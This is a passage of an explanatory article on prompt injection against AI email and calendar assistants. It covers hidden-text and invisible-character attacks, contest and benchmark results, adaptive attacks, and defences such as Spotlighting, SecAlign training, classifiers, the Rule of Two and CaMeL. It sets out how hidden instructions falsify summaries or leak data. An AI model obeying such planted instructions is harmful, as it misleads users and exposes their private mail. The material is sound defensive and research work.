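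Gibney's ten-out-of-ten result is less conclusive than it sounds because he set the model's temperature, which controls how much randomness enters its choice of words, to zero. Ten runs of the same email at that setting are close to one run repeated. He also tested only one message and one model, and he left out every recommended safeguard, so that by his own account nobody could build a more vulnerable system of this type. The 0din report concerns a real product but gives no success rate. Together, both sources show that hidden text can falsify a summary without leaving a trace in it, but not how often this would happen in a product people use today.

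The August test also combined invisibility with explicit instructions. Gibney separated the two in a second study, published on 28 September. He prepared six emails, with the false details in plain view, after thirty blank lines, or hidden (Ahmed, 2026, *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*). He tested each placement with and without an explicit instruction to the model, and again ran each email ten times (三村, 2026, *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*). The false amount and date appeared in all sixty summaries. The instructions affected what the summaries left out. In the three versions that included them, all four of the true facts Gibney was checking for disappeared.

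The thirty blank lines push the false details below the edge of the window, where a recipient would probably never scroll. This makes the details low-visibility text, but they are still technically visible, so a cleaning program that removed only invisible text would leave the email unchanged.

The only harm in these tests was a wrong summary, which could still lead somebody to pay the wrong sum or miss a meeting. Gibney told ReversingLabs that a summariser with permission to send emails or approve requests would be a much more serious target.

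### Ways of handling it, and what each costs

A program can go through a message's markup and remove hidden elements. Comments are easy to remove because no recipient was ever meant to read them. Text hidden by styling is harder to identify. White letters are invisible on a white page but legible on a dark banner, so a rule that deletes all white text will delete some headlines. A more careful rule has to work out the background, size and position of every element, and a sender needs only one combination that the rule overlooks. Strict rules also remove preview lines and accessibility labels. Gibney recommends instead passing on only the text that the recipient's program displays. This is closer to the principle of removing what the reader cannot see, but the software must then render every message the same way the user's own mail program does.

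Developers cannot rely on the mail system to remove hidden text. Gibney found that Outlook's editor strips styles that hide text when someone pastes them into a new message. When he sent the email from a program instead, the styles remained in the message and Outlook applied them when it arrived.

**Normalising characters** means removing invisible characters or replacing them with plain equivalents. Microsoft recommends doing this before any keyword filter runs, and again before an assistant receives the mail. The step is fast and needs no rendering, but it depends on a list of characters, and the obvious lists have gaps. 4n6Beat's *Phishing subjects with invisible characters* points out that a standard Unicode normalisation routine leaves soft hyphens in place, so programmers must remove them explicitly. In January 2026 the security company FireTail tried a related trick that hides text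 behind an emoji. According to Security Boulevard (2026), it worked on Gemini and, at the second attempt, on Grok, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant. The results do not show whether those four stripped the characters or received them and ignored the hidden message.

Removing too many kinds of characters damages legitimate text. Persian and several Indian languages need zero-width characters for correct spelling, and Future AGI's glossary warns that blocking everything outside the basic English character set breaks text in other languages. The glossary also points out that if a company logs only the cleaned text, its investigators have no record of what the sender wrote. Keeping the original where people can examine it but the model cannot read it avoids this problem.

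**Reading an image of the message.** Software can render the email as an image and extract the words by optical character recognition (OCR). Microsoft's email filter, Defender for Office 365, can do this. The image contains no comments or zero-width characters, so the method handles several kinds of hidden text at once without needing a list of them. It is slower than reading the source, and the image omits link destinations and labels for screen readers. OCR can also misread characters. Microsoft describes the method as a way of filtering mail, where a few misread letters do little harm, but errors matter more when an assistant has to quote a message accurately, for example to give an invoice number.

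**Showing the user what was hidden.** Figueroa suggests that Google let users ask why a line appears in a summary and see the hidden text that caused it. Nothing is deleted, so legitimate uses of hidden text still work, and the user gets evidence to act on. But the user sees the hidden text only after the model has read it. This helps with a false summary, which the user can still disregard, but does little about a message the assistant has already sent. Checking also takes attention, which the summary was meant to save. If every newsletter with a hidden preview line produced a notice, most people would soon ignore the notices.

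**Treating hidden text as a warning sign.** Figueroa also advises companies to quarantine emails that contain concealed elements. Hidden text is often a sign of a malicious email even when it contains no instructions. IT Brew reports that Sublime Security found phishing emails padded with invisible but harmless prose, including a sportswear newsletter and an entire romance novel, apparently to make the messages look innocent to AI-based filters. Sublime did not see the tactic succeed. Legitimate newsletters also contain hidden text, so a quarantine rule has to distinguish them from malicious emails. This should be easier with tag characters, because ordinary mail hardly ever contains them. Microsoft tested this on its own traffic.

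### Microsoft's study of invisible characters in mail

Microsoft's researchers looked for hidden injections in email with a rule that flagged any message containing a tag character. The rule repeatedly caught legitimate messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which Unicode builds from tag characters, so the researchers made an exception for those three flags. Most of the remaining hits came from email security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers who were forwarding or testing such messages.

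The rule flagged more than 1.3 million messages on 9 February 2026, up from roughly 21,000 the day before. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million later that month. It fell almost to nothing every weekend, as one would expect from scheduled bulk mailing, and dropped sharply after 15 May. About 96% of the flagged messages fitted the pattern of one campaign, which offered business loans and credit from disposable domains with financial names.

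The researchers examined a sample of these messages and found no instructions to an assistant. The senders had placed a single invisible character inside words such as "funding", so that keyword filters would miss them but recipients would still see them as normal. Filters based on machine learning may also fail, because they first divide text into tokens, and the extra character can split a familiar token into two unfamiliar fragments. Spammers have split words with zero-width spaces for years. Microsoft attributes the choice of tag characters here to the attention they had received in AI security research.

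Microsoft reports that other layers of its protection, such as checks on the reputation of the sender and the links, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* concludes that the campaign failed, which is true for Microsoft's own filters. ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform that the senders abused, also says that its moderation produces the same result with or without the invisible characters. Neither company's statement covers other mail providers, and the senders kept using the technique for three months.

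The finding supports normalisation, since the same step that removes a smuggled instruction also restores the split word. It also suggests that tag characters are weak evidence of an injection. During those months, an alarm triggered by them would nearly always have flagged a bad sender but misidentified the method. The study cannot settle how common hidden injections are, because it covered only a sample and its rule detected only tag characters. It would not have counted an instruction hidden in a comment or in tiny letters.

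### Google's reason for leaving invisible characters alone

FireTail had earlier tested ASCII smuggling on Gemini. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation whose title the user saw as "Meeting." but Gemini read as a meeting with optional attendance. The tests also made Gemini report a different organiser's name and meeting link. The recipient did not have to accept the invitation first. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes the same weakness in emails that Gemini summarises.

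Google declined to treat this as a security flaw. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes the company as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". This argument has some merit, because a stranger can also put a false organiser in an invitation in visible text, and Gemini may repeat it just as readily.

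The word "only" is harder to accept, because Nassi and colleagues had already used event titles to make Gemini operate a boiler, and an invisible sentence in a title enters the context by the same route. The second half of the argument also leaves out the user's ability to check. Someone who is told that a meeting is optional can look at the calendar and see a lie written in ordinary text, but not one written in tag characters. Microsoft in effect recommends the opposite policy, which is to normalise text before an assistant reads it, and it had to make exceptions for only three flag emoji in legitimate mail.

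### The objection from visible text

Google's reasoning points to the main objection to removing hidden text, which is that visible text can mislead an assistant too. Cleaning would not have changed the office prose of the EchoLeak and ReLeak emails. In Gibney's second study, the false amount reached every summary even when it was visible and had no instruction attached. A developer who removed all hidden text from every message would therefore still have an assistant that acts on strangers' text, and might trust it more than before because the content had passed a check.

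Defenders of cleaning can accept all of this and still want to remove hidden text. When an outsider has to write in plain view, a recipient may find the message odd and report it, and this risk grows with the number of recipients. Hidden text avoids that risk, because even a careful recipient who reads every visible line finds nothing to report. Cleaning removes the attacks that the user has no chance to notice, and the main loss is some preview lines, labels and unusual characters.

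## Teaching models and filters to ignore instructions in content

Because visible text can mislead an assistant too, other developers leave the content largely as it is and try to change how the model reads it. They think a model can learn to recognise whose words carry authority. A good secretary does not send a stranger the payroll file just because the stranger demands it in a letter. If a model can learn the same habit, its developer has to teach it only once, and every mail program, calendar and browser built on the model benefits. Users lose no functions and have nothing extra to approve.

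The best evidence for this view is that such training carries over to situations it did not cover. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on general exercises with no mailbox or tools. The attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, a set of tests in which the model uses tools. When the researchers asked the model to rephrase sentences that were themselves commands, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% before the training. It had apparently learned to treat commands as text to work on, rather than simply to stop noticing them.

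### Marking third-party content

The simplest method requires no training. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of it, developed at Microsoft. In each, the software alters third-party text before adding it to the context. The system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model never to follow instructions in the altered text.

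| Version | What the software does | "Lunch on Friday" becomes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a symbol before and after the text | `<<Lunch on Friday>>` | A sender who knows the symbols can imitate them |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a rare character | `Lunch^on^Friday` | May not suit some texts, such as program code |
| Encoding | Rewrites the text in a standard code | `THVuY2ggb24gRnJpZGF5` | Weaker models misread it |

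Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without any defence, about 60% of the attacks succeeded. Asking the model to ignore such instructions made almost no difference. Delimiting halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not reduce the model's accuracy on four standard language tests, but encoding did. GPT-4 handled encoded text well. The results show that marking helps, but they don't establish how much it would help against a careful sender today, because all the attacks were variations on one crude instruction and the models date from 2023.

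Hines and colleagues attribute the effect to the mark on every word of the email, which continuously signals where the text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a different explanation. Google's researchers tested the method on Gemini by inserting a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. They found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text, which made the model less likely to treat the text as a command. They expected it to work poorly in some languages. If they are right, the marker is more like the invisible characters that spammers put inside "funding" than like a label, and the method could work without the model identifying who wrote the email.

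### Training a model to rank its sources

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, including programs supplied by strangers. It proposes a more thorough remedy, which is to train the model to follow the more privileged source when two instructions conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), OpenAI used artificial examples of conflict to teach GPT-3.5 three levels of privilege. The 2026 paper uses five levels, and its training method penalises the model more for breaking a rule near the top, for instance by letting a tool result override the platform's safety policy.

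A ranking of instructions helps only if the model detects a conflict between them. The ReLeak emails presented their instructions as steps Copilot had to take to complete the user's task, so they did not appear to conflict with the user's request.

SecAlign avoids this difficulty by teaching the model a stricter rule, never to follow instructions in third-party content. Meta-SecAlign is an improved version.

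1. The researchers take an ordinary exercise consisting of an instruction and some data. In their example, the instruction asks for a recipe for a given dish, and the data is the word "omelette".
2. They insert an unrelated instruction into the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga.
3. The original model answers each instruction separately, without the other present. The recipe becomes the preferred answer and the history of yoga the rejected one.
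4. They train the model on many such examples to favour the preferred answer.

The last step minimises a quantity called the loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the doctored exercise, y_w is the recipe and y_l is the text about yoga. π_θ is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the recipe becomes more likely than it was in the original model, or the yoga answer less likely. Comparing with the original model discourages unnecessary changes to the model's other behaviour.

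The original SecAlign always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in a real assistant is often the user's request. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the insertions at the beginning. It also trains on the model's own answers, whereas SecAlign used answers from an older model.

Both OpenAI's method and SecAlign rely on the surrounding software to label each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes correct labelling more important, because a trained model gives more weight to any text with a privileged label. If an application mistakenly gives a stranger's email that label, the training makes the model more likely to follow instructions in the email. Even correct labels are not enough, since Ye and colleagues found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking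 depends more on the style of the text than on its tags.

### Classifiers that read the content first

A developer can also check content before it reaches the main model, without changing the model. Meta's Prompt Guard is a classifier that scores each retrieved text by how much it resembles an injection, and the software blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers usually build such classifiers from BERT, an older and much smaller type of language model, and train them on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. The version of Prompt Guard they tested has 86 million parameters, about one eight-hundredth as many as the Llama model above. It therefore takes little compute to run on every message, and developers can add it to any product.

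Microsoft offers a similar classifier, Prompt Shield, trained on its own private data. Copilot's classifier for cross-prompt injection, which the EchoLeak email evaded, has the same task. A classifier given only the email has no information about what the user asked for. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) later found that Prompt Guard did little better than chance on politely persuasive emails.

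### Fixed attacks on a simulated office

Researchers often compare these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates a user's accounts, and its Workspace tests cover office tasks involving email, calendars and files. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's. In one, the user asks the assistant to reschedule an appointment, while the attacker wants it to delete a file from the user's cloud drive. The attacker's text appears in material that the tools return, and a program then checks which of the two tasks the assistant carried out.

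| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.4% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Llama with SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% |
| Llama with Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% |

SecAlign's perfect score is misleading because the model completed so few tasks of any kind that it had little chance of completing an attacker's. Meta-SecAlign blocked nearly as many attacks as SecAlign, and it completed more ordinary tasks than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues could not fully explain the gain in ordinary tasks, and it did not appear in the other models they trained.

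The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 supports the case for training, though OpenAI may also have changed protections outside the model. But the improvement covers only one kind of harm. On another benchmark, SEP, where the model writes an answer without using tools, the injected instruction succeeded against GPT-5 in 52.6% of cases and against Gemini 3 Pro in 74.6%. A model may resist a stranger's request to delete a file and still let the stranger influence what it writes, which is the weakness behind the false email summaries in Gibney's experiments.

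AgentDojo's attacks also follow fixed templates, so a defence can score well by learning to recognise those templates without learning to resist other attacks.

### A contest against an email assistant

To collect more varied attacks, Microsoft and its partners invited the public to attack a simulated email assistant. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMail-Inject* that 839 people made 461,640 attempts in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message to a given address. They knew how the defences worked and learned after each attempt how far it had got, but did not see the system prompt or the assistant's answers.

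The contest had four scenarios.

- The user asks for a summary of the two latest emails, one of which is the attacker's.
- The user asks for a summary of the ten latest emails, with the attacker's in the middle.
- The user asks about a project, and the assistant must first retrieve the attacker's email in its search.
- The user asks about a budget, and the attacker's email must also get the assistant to send out a profit forecast from another email.

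In the first phase, the organisers combined each scenario with two models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and five defences, which made 40 challenges. The first two defences were Spotlighting and Prompt Shield. The third, an "LLM judge", was a language model prompted to flag injections. The fourth, TaskTracker, compared the model's internal activations before and after it read the emails, looking for signs that its task had changed. The fifth combined the other four.

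Fewer than 1% of the roughly 371,000 attempts in this phase succeeded completely. That figure depends heavily on how many hopeless attempts people submitted, so Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer the team success rate, the number of teams that solved a challenge divided by the number that tried it. The table below gives the rates for GPT-4o-mini in the budget scenario. The last column is an average over the first phase's scenarios and counts only teams that eventually succeeded.

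| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (Prompt Shield) | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |
| All combined | 17% | – |

A few teams needed very many attempts, so the averages are higher than the number a typical successful team needed. The ranking of the defences is more informative, and combining them clearly helped.

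One reason is that disguising an attack weakened it. The assistant tried to send a message in about 19% of the cases that a defence detected, but in only 4% of those that went undetected. An attacker who makes an injection vague enough to pass the filter may also make it too vague for the model to follow.

In the second phase, which used stronger versions of the defences, nobody defeated the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but participants made only a quarter as many attempts as in the first phase. The organisers also changed several defences at once, so they could not tell which change had helped.

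Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest on other models, without adapting the attacks to them. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini, 32% against Meta-SecAlign and 22.8% against GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting. Meta-SecAlign still did better than GPT-4o, but its 1.9% on AgentDojo was a poor guide to how it would handle emails written by inventive people.

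### False alarms in an ordinary mailbox

Detection rates from a contest are a poor guide to daily use, because nearly all real mail is harmless. If 10 of 10,000 messages are malicious, a filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will flag about 110 messages, of which about 100 are harmless.

- Malicious messages caught: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10
- Harmless messages flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9, or about 100

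Only about one flagged message in eleven is an attack, so an assistant that refuses to read flagged mail misses about 100 genuine messages to stop 10 malicious ones. If half of all messages were malicious, nearly every flag would be right, even with the same filter accuracy.

Abdelnabi and colleagues measured false alarms on 1,000 staff emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. Researchers often use Enron's emails as a sample of office correspondence. The table below applies their rates to the same 10,000 messages. They measured catch rates separately, on attacks from the contest's first phase, so the last two columns are only a rough guide.

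| Detector | Attacks caught in the contest | False alarms on Enron mail | Of 10 attacks, caught | Of 9,990 harmless messages, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60–68% | 0% | 6–7 | 0 |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 5% | 10 | 500 |
| All detectors together | 99.8% | 10% | 10 | 1,000 |

The zero for the text classifier comes from a sample of 1,000, so the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, which would mean some 30 false alarms. The detector that raised no false alarms in the sample misses at least a third of the attacks, while the one that misses almost none flags one in twenty harmless emails. Office mail is difficult for these detectors because colleagues constantly ask each other to send reports and forward messages. Combining detectors worked very well in the contest, but it also increases the number of false alarms.

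### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that most published success rates for defences come from tests that are too easy. They tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises repeatedly against the particular defence. Some of the defences were designed to stop injection, and others to stop users from misusing a model themselves.

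The injection tests mostly used an automated search. A language model proposed new versions of the injected text, and the software tried them on the defended assistant. Another model scored how close each version came to succeeding, and the search continued from the promising ones. It made up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo tests.

| Model | Added defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median attempts to first success |
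|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Prompt Guard | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign training | 5% | 96% | 37 |

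The medians leave out tests that the search never solved. GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack but failed three in four tests against the search, so a perfect score on fixed attacks is weak evidence of security. It was still the hardest model to attack, and its built-in resistance made more difference than Prompt Guard did. This favours training the model over adding a filter, although Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search would defeat the trained model too.

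People did even better than the search. More than 500 competed for $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 cases that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison somewhat favors the people, since many of them attempted each case and the search had a single run.

The search used the assistant's outputs and, in the tests of filters, the filter's confidence score, neither of which is available to a stranger sending an email. Nasr and colleagues gave it this access because security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the system. An outsider can also get some of this knowledge by practising on their own account with the same product, and can practise unnoticed on a downloaded copy of an open model such as Meta-SecAlign.

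Chen and colleagues accept that this result applies to their own method. They tested it with a gradient-based attack, which uses a model's internal values to find effective wording. The attack still succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 47.1% of cases, compared with 98.1% for the untrained model.

### Results for recent commercial models

Some developers publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks at release. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the card's benchmark with the security company Gray Swan and British and American government institutes. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios, which cover coding, using tools and operating graphical interfaces. It replaced one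 that Claude models had almost mastered.

| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 20.0% |

These results are much better than those of 2025, but Anthropic helped design the test and its own model came first. Fifteen attempts using existing attacks, even strong ones, are also a milder test than revising one attack hundreds of times against a particular model.

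Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The "may" is justified, because a caution in the alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also applies here: seeing no failures in tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol", without giving a rate for either model. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few attacks succeeded directly through the chat, but more did through tools and outside content. Email assistants are exposed to the second kind of attack. Gemini 3 Pro's result on AgentDojo was 2.3%, but on a harder test by Gray Swan, models such as Gemini 3 Pro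 and GPT-5.1 had attack success rates as high as 92%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

The setting can matter more than the model, so a single attack success rate for a model can be misleading. VentureBeat compares two February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

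### What a low success rate means

Critics of this approach object that an attacker does not have to stop after one attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of success after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attempts are evidently not independent, since some targets withstand repeated attacks while others fail early. Critics who use this formula therefore overstate the danger, but an attacker with 100 attempts was still about 13 times as likely to succeed as one with a single attempt.

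An attacker can also spread the attempts over many people. If an email works on 0.2% of the assistants that read it, sending it to 10,000 users would produce about 20 successes on average. The actual number could easily be zero or in the thousands, because many of those users have the same assistant with the same weaknesses. An attacker who has practised on a private account can send only the version that worked, so the victim's mail provider sees one message with no failed attempts before it.

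The laboratories reply that no layer has to be perfect, because each one increases the effort an attack requires. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic tested one system against an adaptive attacker and treated the remaining 1% success rate as a "meaningful risk". Microsoft combines strict system prompts, Spotlighting and Prompt Shields. The LLMail-Inject results support this, since the full combination stopped most of the teams that got past a single defence.

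How much harder an attack becomes depends on who is attacking. Five hundred attempts take a person days, and many would give up, but a program can make them easily. In the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, even the best-protected combinations that the search broke needed a median of only about 110 attempts, about eight times the 13 needed for Gemini with no added defence. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a useful but limited layer, because filters stop careless and opportunistic attackers.

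The two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. *SecAlign* (2024) does not present its method as a complete solution, and Chen and colleagues write that the problem remains unsolved. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a developer should entrust to a model that resists most attacks. A 2% failure rate is tolerable if the worst result is a wrong meeting time in a summary, but it is much harder to accept if the assistant can send the payroll file to a stranger, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

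## Limiting what a misled assistant can do

A developer who will not accept even a small chance of the payroll file reaching a stranger can build the assistant with no way to send it. People who hold this third view assume that some injections will succeed, so they limit the harm the assistant can do when one does.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an assistant has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. If ordinary software enforces this, the protection does not depend on recognising an attack, and an attacker cannot succeed by rewording the email or trying repeatedly.

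Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also point to computer vision, where researchers have worked for over a decade without making image classifiers immune to doctored pictures. They expect language models to remain vulnerable too, but think that a developer can still build a secure system around a vulnerable model by limiting what the model can do. They doubt that anyone can build a secure general-purpose assistant with today's models, and recommend building assistants for particular jobs instead.

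### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an assistant with all three into handing over private data, and removing any one of them prevents the theft.

A mailbox holds both private correspondence and messages from strangers, which are two of the three conditions that let an attacker steal data. An assistant that reads the whole inbox must therefore give up the third, a way to send data out. Removing its ability to send email is not enough, because Willison also counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show a link for the user to click.

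Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect injections, an assistant working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally

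Meta applies the rule to an imaginary "Email-Bot" that reads mail and sends replies.

| Properties kept | Restriction on the assistant | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from anyone else |
| A and C | It has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment | Nearly everything an email assistant is for |
| A and B | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Unsupervised replies to new contacts |

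The Rule of Two covers more kinds of harm than the trifecta. It applies to the case in which Gemini switched on a boiler, because a home heating system is a sensitive system and switching it on is a change. The trifecta does not apply, because no data left the account. Developers also have to count changes to the calendar under property C. Restricting whom the assistant may email would not have stopped the leak that Miggo found, because Gemini sent no message.

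Limiting the assistant to trusted senders does not fully protect it, since a friend may forward a stranger's message. For most people, the only practical choice is the last row of the table, in which the assistant reads everything but cannot act freely. Meta allows an assistant to change configuration during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently switch off communication before opening internal files.

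### Answering a sender's question

Both rules treat the assistant as a single unit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to divide it into parts with different powers, and apply three of them to an email and calendar assistant. One of their sample requests is a hard case, in which the user asks the assistant to find the information an email's sender wants in the user's recent mail and send it in a reply.

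Suppose a supplier sends an email that asks for a delivery date and also contains an injection. An ordinary assistant reads the email, searches the mailbox, and decides after each result what to do next. The injection can influence each of those decisions.

Under **plan-then-execute**, the assistant fixes its list of actions after reading the user's request but before reading any mail. Here the list would be to open the email, search recent messages, write a reply and send it. The injection cannot add a step, such as deleting a message or creating an event, but it can still influence the content of the steps, including the search terms and the text of the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the assistant could be led to search for additional secrets and encode them in the reply as invisible characters. The assistant also cannot take useful actions that the plan did not foresee.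 If the supplier turns out to want a meeting, the assistant cannot check the calendar without a new request.

**Code-then-execute.** The assistant writes its plan as a short program. For this request it might look like this:

```
email    = open_selected_email()
question = ask_reader("What does the sender want to know?", email)
results  = search_recent_mail(question)
reply    = ask_reader("Answer the question", email, results)
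send_email(to=email.sender, body=reply)
```

A program can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle requests that a fixed list cannot, such as telling all the user's regular collaborators about a holiday without knowing in advance how many there are. As with a fixed list, an injection cannot change the order of actions but can still change their contents. The program also shows which values were used to produce others, which is useful once software can check them.

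**Dual LLM.** *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads third-party content. A quarantined model reads the content but has no tools. It puts its answers into named variables, which the privileged model can pass on without seeing their contents. Ordinary software inserts the text when a tool needs it. An injection in the supplier's email therefore never reaches the model that selects the actions. But it can still make the quarantined model, which has both the email and the search results, write a doctored reply. The privileged model also cannot detect that an email is odd or that an answer misses the point, because it sees neither.

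The separation works only if the planner doesn't receive the output. Injections by Nassi and colleagues reached Gemini's orchestrator in early 2025 because it did receive the output.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the three patterns to reduce an email assistant's usefulness only slightly, since the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. In the supplier's case, however, none of the patterns fully prevents a leak, because the attacker is the person the user wants to reply to. The assistant can follow the correct plan and write to the correct recipient and still include information it should not share.

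### CaMeL

The Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) gives a simpler example of the same weakness. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the document's name and Bob's address are both in some meeting notes. The privileged model makes a correct plan. But when the quarantined model reads the notes, an injection in them leads it to return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the assistant sends the document there.

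Their remedy, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds labels to the data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of tomorrow's meeting. In simplified form, the program is:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's address?", email)
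send_email(to=address, body="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

1. The privileged model writes this program, in a restricted version of the Python programming language, from the user's request alone.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the email and attaches labels, called capabilities, that record where the text came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns Bob's address. It has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.
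4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address is as untrustworthy as the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool. If the address is one that the user's policy trusts, the message goes out. If it is unknown, the software can ask the user.

An attacker who replaces Bob's address with their own still misleads the quarantined model, but the interpreter's check then either blocks the message or triggers a question to the user. The interpreter is ordinary code, so no wording can make it skip the check.

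Willison quotes the claim by Debenedetti and colleagues that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later tests by others support the claim for security but not for usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code to run on all of AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the paper's own design. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policy checks, and it completed half as many tasks with the checks on.

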